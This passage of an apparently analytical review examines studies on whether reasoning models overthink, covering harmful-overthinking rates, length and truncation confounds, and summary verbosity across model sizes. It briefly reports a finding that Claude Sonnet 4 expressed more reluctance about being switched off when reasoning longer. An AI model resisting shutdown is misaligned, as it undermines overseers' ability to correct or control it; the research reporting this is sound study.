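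They ran two text models, Qwen3 and the science-focused InternS1, on GPQA and on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition:

| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right at the end | Right at some point | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
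| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

On GPQA, Qwen3 got 44.2% of the questions wrong, and on half of those it had been right earlier. The verbose rate can't be higher than the share of questions answered correctly at the end, and may be slightly lower, because a few models may have stopped as soon as they had the answer.

Five models that read images as well as text had lower harmful rates on most tests:

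| Model | AI2D (diagrams) | VMCBench (mixed) | MMStar (mixed) | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 9.2% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 14.2% |

DualMind-VLM, trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, had the lowest rate on all four. It also wasted the fewest steps after first reaching the right answer, about 5 per trace, compared with 15 to 18 for R1-VL. The highest rate among these models was R1-VL's 23.3% on MathVision, a harder set of math problems.

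Caldarella and colleagues had an LLM judge examine 4,842 traces in which a model reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one, comparing the last correct point in each trace with its end. The models more often misread the image on a second look or changed their conclusion without a good reason than made an arithmetic slip. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause of error for any model on any test. In one trace about a food web, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, but then switched to herring, although in its own explanation herring would increase.

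### Were those answers ever really right?

The researchers use the answer key to find the first point at which the forced answer is correct, so the harmful rate will include some lucky guesses. Suppose a model makes four independent random guesses at a four-option question along the trace, and the last is its final answer. The last guess is wrong 75% of the time, and at least one of the earlier three is right 58% of the time. So 43% of such questions would count as harmful overthinking, even though the model never knew the answers.

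Caldarella and colleagues reply that if the early right answers were lucky guesses, models should lose them most often on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. They found the opposite. Of the questions that the image models solved at some point, 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-answer ones ended with a wrong answer. The reply is reasonable, but the two groups contain different questions, and the free-answer ones may be harder. Asking the same questions with and without options would be a better check.

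AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing can't explain a harmful rate of 33.3%. But a model torn between two plausible results could still produce the right one without having settled on it. The AIME figures also seem to come from very few traces. Every percentage is a whole number of twelfths for Qwen3 and of eighteenths for InternS1, which would be unlikely with many more than 12 and 18 traces, respectively.

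The harmful rate counts only losses. Over the whole trace, reasoning raised Qwen3's GPQA score from 37.0% to 55.8%, so a model that never reasoned would do much worse than one that sometimes reasons too long. The 77.9% that Qwen3 would get by stopping at the ideal moment is out of reach in practice, because only someone with the answer key knows when that is. (A simple rule that stopped the image models once their answer had settled lowered accuracy slightly.)

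### Why the longest traces score worst

A more common approach is to sort traces by length and compare accuracy. Zhai and colleagues did this for 450 MATH-500 traces per model, in ten groups of 45. Here are seven of the ten groups for two of the models:

| Group | DeepSeek-R1, average words | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, average words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
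| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% and falls to 44.4% in the longest tenth of its traces. Qwen3's accuracy falls by 31 points between the second and ninth length groups and recovers only in the last, though Zhai and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. That recovery could be due to chance, because each group has 45 traces and up to three of them come from the same problem.

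Hard problems produce long traces, so neither column shows that length did any harm. Among the MATH-500 problems that R1 solved, it needed an average of 1.6 steps before it could give the right answer on the easiest and 19.0 on the hardest.

Sorting reasoning traces by length can make longer reasoning look harmful when the real difference is problem difficulty. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems, always in about 300 words, and 40% of hard problems, always in about 4,000. Length makes no difference within either group, but when all the traces are sorted by length, accuracy seems to fall from 95% to 40% as the model thinks longer.

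Researchers can avoid this by making comparisons within a single problem, either by testing several points in one trace, as Caldarella and colleagues did, or by comparing a short and a long attempt.

### When the token limit arrives first

R1's accuracy may instead have fallen because Zhai and colleagues limited each trace to 8,192 tokens. In the arithmetic study by Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen3 models wrote roughly one word for every two tokens. If R1 is similar, its longest traces, at about 4,500 words, come to around 9,000 tokens. The limit would cut off traces of about that length, leaving no answer to mark.

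The other models fit this explanation. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces also reached at most about 4,700 words, and its accuracy in the longest group was only 24.4%. QwQ-32B's longest traces averaged about 7,100 words and Qwen3's about 8,900, too many to fit in 8,192 tokens, so the limit apparently did not apply to them in the same way, and neither model's accuracy fell sharply. The accuracy figures don't separate unfinished traces from wrong ones, so we can't tell how much of R1's drop comes from the limit.

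Truncation can lower a model's score even when further reasoning doesn't change its right answer. Suppose a model finds the answer after 600 tokens and spends another 900 checking it before stating it. With no token limit, the checking only takes extra time. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the output is cut off before the model gives its answer.

Srivastava and colleagues tested two Microsoft models on simple arithmetic, with and without a 1,024-token limit. Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% without the limit and 53.5% with it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason for longer, fell from 69.5% to 44.3%. Both models normally use more than 6,000 tokens on such problems, so the limit cut off most responses long before they were finished.

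The same study combines accuracy and length in what it calls the Overthinking Score. It first converts a model's average token count, T, into an efficiency between 0 and 1:

efficiency = 1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

Here T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest averages among all the models tested. The score is then

Overthinking Score = 2 × accuracy × efficiency / (accuracy + efficiency)

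The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and efficiency, so higher is better. A model with 90% accuracy and 10% efficiency scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18. Phi-4 scored 0.863, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.234.

The score weights accuracy and brevity equally, so a terse model that is right 10% of the time and 90% efficient also gets 0.18. The score also depends on which models are compared, so adding one extremely wordy model would raise T_max and improve nearly every other model's score. Because brevity directly raises the score, a low score can't show that a model's extra reasoning made its answers worse.

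Srivastava and colleagues report that reasoning models generate about 18 times as many tokens as standard ones, but that figure matches a single pair, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and plain Phi-4. In that pair, the plain model was also 9 points more accurate. In the smaller Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, however, training for reasoning raised accuracy from 54.6% to 70.2% while multiplying the tokens by 11.

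### Long and short attempts at the same problem

For each task, Gema and colleagues compared attempts at the same questions in two ways. In one, they asked the model for different amounts of thinking. In the other, they let the model decide how long to think, collected five attempts at each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest. Each rank then includes one attempt at every question, so the longer attempts can't score worse merely because their questions were harder.

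They describe five kinds of failure:

| Task | What happened as models reasoned for longer |
|---|---|
| Count two objects, with irrelevant numbers or code in the prompt | Claude models increasingly worked the irrelevant material into the answer |
| Answer a trivial question worded like a famous paradox | OpenAI's o-series models resisted distraction but tried to solve the paradox |
| Predict a student's grade from their habits | Several models relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress |
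| Solve a logic puzzle with many linked clues | Models tested too many hypotheses and second-guessed sound deductions |
| Say how they feel about being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance |

The paradox questions resemble well-known paradoxes but have trivial answers. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant material that made the paradox harder to recognise, which suggests that recognising the paradox had misled it.

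(The fifth kind of failure has no answer key. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's replies that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose slightly.)

The counting task gives the best evidence that longer reasoning can itself lower accuracy. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. With irrelevant numbers in the prompt, its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, and with irrelevant code it dropped to about 80% when the researchers asked for more thinking. Differences in difficulty can hardly explain these drops, because the researchers set the thinking budget, the questions stayed the same, and the answer was always 2.

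DeepSeek-R1 showed a larger drop in accuracy, but it is harder to interpret. With five distractors, its shortest attempts were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. The drop appeared only when R1 set its own reasoning length, not when the researchers asked for more thinking. R1 may sometimes have been misled by a distractor early on, which made the trace both long and wrong. If so, the extra length didn't cause the error.

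The logic puzzles follow the same pattern. When the length was left to the model, longer attempts did worse in all three of the main models. With requested budgets, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, while o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. Truncation probably isn't the main cause, since solving the largest puzzle directly takes about 6,400 tokens and the limit was 16,000 tokens of reasoning, though an attempt with enough detours could still have reached that limit.

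For the grade predictions, including a few examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected the problem. On GSM8K and three other standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer, so Gema and colleagues had to build special tasks to find the effect. Their counting questions still resemble a common situation in real use, where a prompt contains a simple request among many irrelevant documents.

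### Thinking too little

A test that only penalises excess will favour models that barely think. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, therefore measured both problems in 33 models. The easy half has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod. A right answer earns

1 − (thinking tokens / 1,000)

and nothing once the model has used 1,000 tokens or more. A right answer after 250 tokens is thus worth 0.75. The hard half has 610 problems, including mazes, logic problems and competition mathematics, which the researchers mark for accuracy with no penalty for length. The overall score combines the two halves with the same formula as the Overthinking Score. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 71.1 out of 100.

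Several Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, which allows a comparison within one model:

| Qwen3 parameters (billions) | Easy, thinking off | Easy, thinking on | Thinking tokens, easy | Hard, thinking off | Hard, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| 235 | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9% | 55.5% |

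On hard problems, thinking roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy and more than tripled the others'. The 14-billion-parameter version, not in the table, went from 14% to 52.4%. With gains this large, thinking seems well worth doing despite the losses that Caldarella and colleagues found.

These gains are somewhat inflated, at least for Qwen3, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only the hard tasks on which the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking beat the 235-billion-parameter model without it by more than 10 points. But Claude Sonnet 4 was not used to select the tasks, and thinking still raised its accuracy on the hard half from 32.1% to 58.3%.

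On the easy half, the Qwen3 models used more than 1,500 thinking tokens on questions that they nearly always got right without thinking. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as overthinking that doesn't improve performance, though accuracy rose slightly at all three sizes in the table. They did find individual questions on which models identified the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Models also thought for longer when a multiple-choice question had more irrelevant options, by about 42 tokens per option. This fits with the distraction that Gema and colleagues saw, although here the extra options mostly added tokens rather than lowering scores.

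### Does the harm grow with size?

None of these studies reports the harmful rate for several sizes of one model family, which an answer would require. The Qwen3 results do set an upper limit on the harm for easy questions, because reasoning can't have spoiled more answers than the model got wrong. With thinking on, the smallest model in the table got 6.2% of the easy questions wrong, the middle one 1.9% and the largest 1.7%, so reasoning can have spoiled very few of the largest model's answers. On hard problems this limit is far too high to be useful, since even the largest model got 44.5% wrong.

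The Phi models show the opposite pattern. Training for reasoning raised the arithmetic score of the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini by almost 16 points and lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 by 7 to 9. This would fit if larger models need fewer steps and so are harmed more by extra ones. But the results cover only one model family and one kind of task, and the versions differ in how Microsoft trained them as well as in size. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also put its answer in the requested format less often than plain Phi-4 (89% of the time against 97%), so some of its lost points may be due to formatting rather than reasoning.

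All the models in these five studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the harmful rate may differ in models from late 2026. The closest newer evidence is on GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Its accuracy on the hard problems that Du and colleagues selected rose with every increase in reasoning effort. Each increase therefore gained more right answers than it lost, but the number lost is unknown because total scores show only the net change.

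## Do larger models and reasoning models write worse summaries?

Summaries are a good test of needless length, because summarizing is mostly deciding what to leave out. Three studies comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones on this task reached different conclusions. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found reasoning models worse on almost every score. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found GPT-5's summaries wordy but unusually complete. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made summaries more complete and more concise.

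Only Zhou and colleagues tested enough model sizes to say much about how size affects summaries. In their results, larger models usually covered more of the source and made fewer false claims, but the largest model in a family was rarely the most concise.

### Overlap with human summaries

Jin and colleagues paired each of three reasoning models with a non-reasoning counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share the same base model, and QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B come from the same family. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 and GPT-4o are related, so that pairing is a guess.

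The models summarised messenger chats (the SAMSum dataset), everyday spoken conversations (DialogSum), Chinese customer-service conversations (CSDS) and long meetings (QMSum). The table gives the reasoning model's figure first. The QMSum scores are averages over three kinds of meeting, weighted by the number of test items.

| Dataset (words in the human summary) | Models | ROUGE-1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
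| SAMSum (20) | o1 / GPT-4o | 45.1 / 47.0 | 29 / 28 |
| | R1 / V3 | 43.9 / 47.2 | 30 / 28 |
| | QwQ / Qwen2.5 | 43.6 / 44.9 | 27 / 30 |
| DialogSum (19) | o1 / GPT-4o | 38.0 / 40.8 | 34 / 31 |
| | R1 / V3 | 37.6 / 41.5 | 30 / 30 |
| | QwQ / Qwen2.5 | 36.1 / 39.2 | 30 / 31 |
| CSDS (47) | o1 / GPT-4o | 51.0 / 53.1 | 39 / 36 |
| | R1 / V3 | 51.5 / 54.4 | 38 / 34 |
| | QwQ / Qwen2.5 | 49.9 / 52.4 | 42 / 38 |
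| QMSum (65) | o1 / GPT-4o | 28.1 / 29.9 | 195 / 162 |
| | R1 / V3 | 24.7 / 27.5 | 207 / 225 |
| | QwQ / Qwen2.5 | 21.4 / 29.4 | 312 / 176 |

The reasoning model lost all twelve comparisons. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to verbosity, but length explains little of it. In six of the twelve, the reasoning model's summaries were closer in length to the human ones than its counterpart's were. Those six include all three comparisons on CSDS, where the human summaries were longer than any model's. On SAMSum, o1 wrote about one word more than GPT-4o. Even if that word were always wasted, removing it would raise o1's score by only about 0.8 points, less than half of the gap between the two models.

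QwQ's result on long meetings is the exception. At QwQ's length of 312 words, a summary can't score above 34 against a 65-word reference, even if it contains every word of the reference. At Qwen2.5's 176 words, the maximum is 54. Based on the average scores, QwQ's summaries shared roughly 40 words with the reference and Qwen2.5's roughly 35. So QwQ probably matched more of the human summary but scored lower because it wrote more words that weren't in it.

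(The paper prints the formula for recall, but a 312-word summary would almost certainly contain more than a fifth of the words in a 65-word one, so the scores must be F1.)

The models' wording differed more consistently than their length. In all twelve comparisons, a larger share of the reasoning model's words did not appear in the conversation. On SAMSum, the share was 68% for o1, 65% for GPT-4o and 60% for the human summaries. This lowers a ROUGE score even when the summary is accurate and short. Scores that compare meaning, such as BERTScore, also favoured the non-reasoning models, though by less. On SAMSum, GPT-4o's BERTScore was 91.2 and o1's was 90.7.

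Jin and colleagues also had LLM judges rank 100 sets of SAMSum summaries. V3 beat R1 and Qwen2.5 beat QwQ, while o1 and GPT-4o were close. These rankings add little independent support, because the three judges were GPT-4o, V3 and Qwen2.5, the non-reasoning models that wrote half of the summaries. The judges were also told to rank summaries by how well they agreed with the human-written summary.

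The journal version of *Reasoning or not?* adds an analysis in which people labelled the errors. It describes one class of models whose reasoning was verbose and redundant, and another that was more concise but made more logical and factual errors. If this pattern holds, training a reasoning model to be brief would not be enough to make its summaries reliable.

### How people rated GPT-5's summaries

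Yuan and Zhang took 100 documents from each of eight datasets, including news, scientific papers, chapters of novels and tables. They tested GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, with a plain request for a summary and with eight more elaborate procedures. They gave three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, only the plain request, which asked for a summary "as concise as possible while fully covering the key points". Each model therefore had to decide how long its summary should be.

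Two PhD students rated some of the summaries from 1 to 5 on three of the datasets:

| System | Conciseness | Completeness | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain request | 4.03 | 3.82 | 4.22 | 4.02 |
| GPT-4.1, best of three drafts | 4.20 | 3.72 | 4.27 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4.1, summarise in chunks, then merge | 3.77 | 3.83 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4.1, pick out key sentences first | 4.42 | 2.77 | 3.98 | 3.72 |
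| GPT-5, plain request | 3.17 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 4.02 |

GPT-5's summaries were the least concise and the most complete. The procedure that produced the most concise summaries also left out the most. GPT-5's gains on the other two scores offset its loss on conciseness, so its average is the same as GPT-4.1's with a plain prompt. Whether GPT-5 wrote worse summaries therefore depends on how much a reader minds the extra length.

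The ratings seem to cover very few documents. All 45 averages behind the table are multiples of 0.05, which would be unlikely with more than about ten documents per dataset. The faithfulness gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The conciseness gap is much larger and appeared on all three datasets.

Across the eight datasets, GPT-5's summaries averaged 36% of the length of the source, compared with 29% for plainly prompted GPT-4.1. But o1's also averaged 29%, so reasoning models don't always write longer summaries. On scientific papers, o1's summaries were shorter than GPT-4.1's (4.0% of the source against 6.5%), and GPT-5's were the longest (10.6%).

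One of the documents explains how to cut vegetables into thin sticks, two to three inches long for cooking or a little longer for eating raw. GPT-5's summary kept this distinction, but the human reference gave two to three inches as the length for everything, so GPT-5's summary was more accurate. GPT-5 also used bullet points, although the prompt had forbidden them. A strict grader could fail the summary for that alone, and the format may have made it look longer to the raters.

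Elaborate prompting often increased length too. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason through the important people, dates and events before writing lengthened its summaries from an average of 29% of the source to 38%, and its ROUGE score fell from 19.2 to 17.5. Letting it write three drafts and choose the best shortened its summaries slightly and raised ROUGE to 19.9. This small gain disappeared when Yuan and Zhang added two example summaries to the prompt, where the plain request scored highest on ROUGE.

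They also report that systems whose summaries were closer to the human ones tended to be less faithful to the source (r = −0.685), but some of the data behind this correlation look wrong. The three-draft method uses the plain prompt for every draft, yet on news articles it scored 6.4 on AlignScore, an automatic test of faithfulness, while the plain prompt scored 83.5. Picking one of three drafts should not make such a difference. The step-by-step method also has identical faithfulness scores with and without example summaries on all eight datasets. The human ratings are few but more believable than this correlation.

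### Reasoning under key-fact scoring

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,800 conversations from 13 datasets and had 28 models summarise each one with the prompt "Summarize the above conversation". They scored the summaries on a benchmark they call OmniCSEval, without comparing them to human ones. They used the key-fact method and measured faithfulness as the share of a summary's separate claims that the conversation supports. The judge matched each key fact to the single sentence that best conveyed it, so a sentence that only repeated an earlier one lowered the conciseness score.

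Five pairs of models allow a fairly close comparison. GLM-4.6 and the two smaller Qwen3 models each ran with thinking switched off and on. The other two pairs are separately trained versions of the same base.

| Model | Completeness, without → with reasoning | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 60.1 → 71.7 | 75.8 → 83.4 | 96.2 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 59.8 → 68.9 | 76.9 → 83.6 | 95.3 → 93.9 |
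| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.9 → 56.8 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 92.9 → 92.6 |

Reasoning improved completeness and conciseness in every pair of models. If long traces led to padded summaries, conciseness should have fallen. The gains were largest on long, complicated conversations. For meetings, R1's summaries conveyed 53.9% of the key facts, compared with 34.2% for V3's.

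Faithfulness fell slightly or stayed the same. For the largest Qwen3 model, the share of unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 6.1%, an increase of almost a third. The smaller drops are less certain. When Zhou and colleagues checked the LLM judge against human labels, its accuracy averaged 87% over supported and unsupported claims, so a half-point difference could reflect how the judge handles one model's style.

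The conciseness gains may also come partly from packing more information into each sentence, which this kind of score rewards. One sample summary of a doctor's appointment crams 56 facts into telegraphic sentences full of semicolons and brackets.

### Larger and smaller models

The same results can be used to compare models of different sizes within a family. Each cell below gives completeness, conciseness and faithfulness. The commercial models' parameter counts are unpublished, so price tier is used instead.

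| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.2 / 77.0 / 93.1 | 73.7 / 83.8 / 95.8 | 81.7 / 80.5 / 96.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6 / 70.1 / 93.4 | 60.2 / 75.9 / 95.5 | 60.1 / 74.0 / 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 57.1 / 83.9 / 95.6 | 58.7 / 85.0 / 95.1 | 70.4 / 81.7 / 96.0 |
| Qwen3, thinking (8, 14 and 235 billion) | 56.8 / 81.3 / 92.6 | 60.0 / 81.6 / 93.8 | 68.9 / 83.6 / 93.9 |
| Qwen3, no thinking (same sizes) | 50.9 / 76.6 / 92.9 | 55.2 / 77.6 / 94.2 | 59.8 / 76.9 / 95.3 |

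The largest model was the most complete and the most faithful in every family except GPT-4.1, where the mini version matched it. The middle-sized model was the most concise in four of the five families. In the fifth, Qwen3 with thinking on, the largest model was the most concise, but it was released later than the two smaller ones, so some of its lead may come from newer training.

The drop in conciseness from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 is some of the best evidence that a larger model includes more than a strict grader wants. About 20% of GPT-5's sentences conveyed no key fact, compared with 16% of GPT-5-mini's. The gap was widest in meetings, where GPT-5 scored 63.6 for conciseness and GPT-5-mini scored 70.5. But GPT-5 also conveyed 81% of the key facts in those meetings, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini, so someone who needs a complete record of a meeting would choose GPT-5. Overall, GPT-5-mini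 scores higher only if conciseness carries more than about 71% of the combined weight, and few graders would weight it that heavily.

The smallest model in a family was never the most concise, so small models have no general advantage in brevity here. They also have more trouble with explicit length limits. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), models had to write summaries of about 100 words. Larger Qwen2.5 models stayed close to that length, while smaller ones more often wrote far too much or too little. The two smallest models also received worse scores for made-up content.

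Evidence against larger models comes mostly from comparisons between families. In *BOE-XSUM* (2025), models condensed Spanish legal notices into a sentence of about 17 words. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion, which wrote much longer summaries. Across all the models, longer summaries tended to be less similar to the human ones (r = −0.82). Within the Gemma 2 family, though, smaller models wrote worse summaries. DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, was one of the two top-ranked models and averaged 19 words per summary, so its reasoning training evidently didn't prevent it from being brief when the task required it.

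*Not too long do read* (2025), which tests models on one-sentence summaries of scientific papers, similarly reports that smaller models such as Gemma 3 wrote summaries closer to human ones than some larger models did. It attributes this to training, which differs between those models as much as size does.

Models from the same family can write summaries of similar length. In *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models for Automated Scoring* (2025), GPT-5 wrote slightly longer summaries of student essays than GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The paper treats the extra length as a benefit because the summaries were meant to keep enough detail for another program to grade the essays.

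### Longer thinking

Yuan and Zhang tested the effect of increasing a model's reasoning, as distinct from turning it on, by raising GPT-5's thinking setting from minimal to high on three datasets. ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same, while both automatic faithfulness scores fell. They suggest that the model starts filling gaps in the source with its own inferences. They report the result only as a graph, and one of the two faithfulness scores is AlignScore, which produced the implausible results described above.

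They also varied the budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which they do give figures:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | ROUGE, news | ROUGE, scientific papers | AlignScore, news | AlignScore, papers | SummaC, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 49.2 | 87.8 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 24.2 | 22.8 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 47.6 |
| 1,024 | 23.7 | 19.5 | 52.8 | 74.7 | 53.2 |

On scientific papers, the largest budget gave the worst AlignScore and the best SummaC. Both metrics are supposed to measure whether the source supports the summary, so at least one of them must be misleading here. The fall in ROUGE on papers is harder to dismiss, but it didn't happen on news.

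Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano used the most thinking tokens of any model they compared, yet its conciseness and faithfulness were middling or poor. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6 also thought for longer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but covered fewer key facts. This doesn't show that the extra thinking hurt them, since weaker models may need more of it. GLM-4.6 also thought for longer about short, simple chats than about long meetings.

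The best evidence on newer models comes from a prompting experiment. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list a document's most important claims and the evidence for each before summarising it. People then compared the results with human-written summaries. The human summary won on faithfulness 65% of the time, down from 68% with the ordinary prompt, and on informativeness 66% of the time, down from 71%. On conciseness, its win rate rose from 49% to 54%. The extra step seems to have made the models' summaries slightly more accurate and informative, but also slightly wordier. With only 120 documents, changes this small could be due to chance.

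*HalluWorld* (2026), which tested a task other than summarisation, found that the thinking setting had little effect on how often GPT-5.5 made false statements about a simulated world. The rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting from none to high.

Using more computation to write several drafts can improve a summary. In *Multi2* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini summarised sets of news articles several times from differently worded prompts, then merged the drafts while consulting the articles again. With six drafts, it included 54.6% of the reference's facts, up from 47.1%. Rereading the source may help more than reasoning longer before the first draft, although nobody has compared the two directly with equal computation.

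### Why the studies disagree

R1 and V3 appear in both Jin's study and Zhou's, so their results can be compared directly. Zhou and colleagues took their everyday chats from SAMSum and DialogSum, two of the datasets Jin and colleagues used. On overlap with the human summaries, V3 beat R1 by 3.3 points on SAMSum and 3.9 on DialogSum. When summaries of chats from the same sources were scored on key facts, R1 beat V3 by 86.4 to 82.1 for completeness and 87.0 to 85.7 for conciseness, and was slightly ahead on faithfulness.

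An example from Jin and colleagues shows how this can happen. Oli tells two friends that there has been a car accident on Circle Drive and that he was trying to get to the Circle Mall. Pavel adds that it's on the news and nobody died, and Katie is relieved. The human-written summary includes the street, the nearby mall and the fact that nobody died. V3's summary leaves out the mall. R1's includes it, but also names all three friends and mentions the news report and Katie's relief.

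Suppose the three pieces of information in the human summary are the key facts. The two scoring methods then give opposite verdicts:

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14 | 28 |
| Words shared with the 15-word human summary | 7 | 9 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 48% | 42% |
| Key facts conveyed | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences that convey a key fact | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Jin and colleagues present this as a case of reasoning making a summary worse. They mark the line about trying to reach the mall as a possible hallucination, although Oli typed it. R1's summary is wordier, and the key-fact method does not detect this because both sentences of the summary contain something important. But V3's summary scores higher on overlap while leaving out information that the human writer chose to include.

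The human summaries in these datasets are also very sparse. Zhou and colleagues scored them by the same method as the models and found that they conveyed only 39% of the key facts in everyday chats and 15% in meetings. Across all the conversations, the human summaries scored below GPT-4.1-nano, the least capable OpenAI model in the test, on all three measures. A model that covers more of the conversation than the human summary does will get a lower overlap score as a result.

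Still, the key facts are not a neutral standard. Gemini 3 Pro, itself a reasoning model, proposed them and then reviewed its own list. People checked only the facts it had rejected on review, so about 94% of the final list had no human check. The list is generous about what counts as key. For a radio report from inside a hurricane, it includes the fact that the plane has four engines, and for a design meeting, the fact that one participant drew a dolphin to represent freedom. A grader who wants the gist in one sentence would call those details padding and prefer the sparse human summary. Reasoning models may also score well partly because they tend to pick the same kinds of facts as Gemini.

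The best summary length depends on the measure, even for the same model. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), factual consistency was best at 50 tokens, ROUGE at 100 and an LLM judge's ratings at 150. Two researchers could run the same models and reach opposite conclusions about verbosity by using different measures.

Example summaries in the prompt probably contributed too. Jin and colleagues included 10 for SAMSum, 20 for DialogSum and 5 for CSDS, and chose those numbers by testing only GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues included none. In Yuan and Zhang's results, two examples raised the ROUGE score of plainly prompted GPT-4.1 by 2.4 points, but GPT-5's by only 1.4 and o1's by 1.2. On SAMSum, the gains were 4.7 points for GPT-4.1 and about 2 for each of the others. GPT-4.1, the non-reasoning model, was apparently better at picking up the examples' style. In the accident example,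 R1 included Katie's relief even though it had written in its trace that the sample summaries leave out extra details.

Examples can't be the whole explanation, because Jin and colleagues used none for the long meetings and the reasoning models still did worse. The models' age can't be either. Zhou and colleagues tested many newer models, but the order of R1 and V3 also reversed, and R1's May 2025 update (the version Zhou and colleagues used) is unlikely to account for such a consistent reversal. The choice of reference or key facts best explains the results. Scoring Jin's original summaries against Zhou's key facts would settle the question with little effort.

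### Human summaries against newer models

The human summaries in the conversation datasets are so sparse that similarity to them is worth very little, but Liu and colleagues found much better ones elsewhere. They compared summaries by five models from 2026 with human references for Chinese novels, science news, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union law. Annotators saw all six summaries of each source without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human summary to any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time, and rated it higher for informativeness and faithfulness. The models did better only on coherence and, in some cases, conciseness.

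This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found the human references worse than every model. The results probably differ because different people wrote the references, for different purposes. Even among Zhou's conversations, the references for medical consultations conveyed 82% of the key facts, more than most of the models did, while those for media interviews conveyed only 18%. Liu and colleagues tested no conversations. They also checked claims against outside sources, which helps human writers who add true background information. But even when they checked only against the source document, the human references fell behind the models on just one of the five datasets.

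To rule out the possibility that the models had seen the references in training, Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write new summaries from the same instructions, with up to two hours for each. The humans' lead over the models in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

The original human summaries were also shorter than the models' on all five datasets, yet raters found them more informative. The human summaries fit more description into each sentence and reorganised the material, whereas the models tended to follow the order of the source. This suggests that much of the models' extra length wasn't needed for completeness, since a person with enough time could fit more of what mattered into fewer words. Raters scored the two about equally for conciseness, so they don't seem to have noticed the difference in length.

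## Why do models write more than they are asked for?

Models seem to write more than they are asked for mostly because post-training has often rewarded long text, although developers rarely intend to make them wordy.

### Rewards learned from people's preferences

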